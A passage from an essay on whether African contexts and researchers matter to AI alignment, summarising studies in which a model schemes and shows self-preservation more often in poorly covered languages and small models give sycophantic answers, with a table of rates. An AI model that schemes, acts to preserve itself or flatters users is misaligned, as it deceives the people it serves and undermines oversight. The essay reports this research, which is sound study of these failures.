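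Engineers in London could have found the fault by simulating a stuck sensor, if they had thought to. African experience is useful here because it suggests what to simulate. Once someone reports the fault, developers everywhere can add it to their tests.

### Whether poorly covered languages expose misalignment

A change of language is another kind of distributional shift. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, schemes more in languages with less training text. Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while pretending to cooperate. One AI system held conversations designed to tempt the model to scheme, and another scored the model's behaviour from 1 to 10.

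The average score was 2.07 in English and Chinese and 34% higher, at 2.77, in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Much of the gap came from one behaviour, self-preservation, on which Vietnamese scored 4.4 while English, Chinese and Arabic scored the minimum of 1. Without that behaviour, the gap falls to 18%. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that translation may have changed some scenarios, and language instructors checked only small samples in Chinese and Spanish. None of the languages is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa.

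Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, ran a much larger test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave six fairly small open models a choice between two fixed answers in 38 languages and recorded which answer each model assigned a higher probability.

| Model | Well-covered languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
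|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The figures show how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group as in the well-covered one but failed badly in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Training data seems to fix the problem for the languages it covers. The test does not measure what the models would write on their own, and larger models may do better.

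Shah and colleagues also class Spanish and Arabic as well covered, while Truong and colleagues do not. Together, the two studies support the idea that a universal weakness can appear more often in some languages. Teams outside Africa found this pattern, and they could extend either test to Hausa or Amharic with the help of native speakers.

### Whose values a model learns

If misalignment works the same way everywhere, a method that prevents it in London should also work in Lagos. This suggests that alignment theory loses little from the absence of African contexts. The claim is most convincing for research on how models acquire goals and techniques that detect deception inside a network.

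One reply is that alignment also requires deciding what the model should aim for. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of five GPT models, whose answers to a values survey most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Suppose a young Kenyan nurse asks whether to spend a third of her salary on her brothers' school fees. A model with such values might tell her to build up her own savings first, advice that her family, and perhaps she too, would find selfish.

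Researchers are now checking newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with survey responses from 13 countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. The Kenyan comparison is in English, so it cannot show how the models answer in Swahili. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examines whether models favour the individual or the group when they advise on personal dilemmas. It used a program instead of human raters to score the advice, which is a drawback if the program has the same leanings as the models.

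People seem to want models that reflect their culture. In a survey for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), more than 80% of respondents called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary". But following that preference would not always be safe. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a model that matched the average view could give a gay teenager dangerous advice. African researchers would also disagree among themselves about when a model should follow local opinion.

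The reply is therefore right that something is lost, but mainly in deciding what models should value. Researchers anywhere could still develop the method for teaching a model those values. Some South African researchers work on both. At a workshop in March 2026, Willem Fourie and Isabel Ray of Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab presented a framework that splits a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, into separate moral components. People could then see how much weight each value gets and debate it openly.

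### Lost talent

The other reply does not depend on African contexts. A gifted researcher might discover how to detect deception in any model, and the field loses that discovery if they never get the training or a job. At the same workshop, which AI Safety South Africa co-hosted, researchers presented work on how AI agents exploit one another and whether models cooperate more with models they regard as similar. AI Safety South Africa's fellows have mentors from groups such as Google DeepMind. The research questions are not specific to Africa, so the work shows that people in Africa can contribute to general alignment research when they have support.

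For a rough upper limit on the talent the field is missing from sub-Saharan Africa, suppose the region's share of safety researchers rose from 1% to 15%, its share of the world's population, and nobody elsewhere left. The field would grow by about 16%. That would be a substantial gain, but it would require far more university places and supervisors than the region has now. The same argument applies to every other region with few safety researchers.

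Fellowship programmes could estimate how much of this talent better support would recover by comparing what narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected African applicants publish over the next five years.
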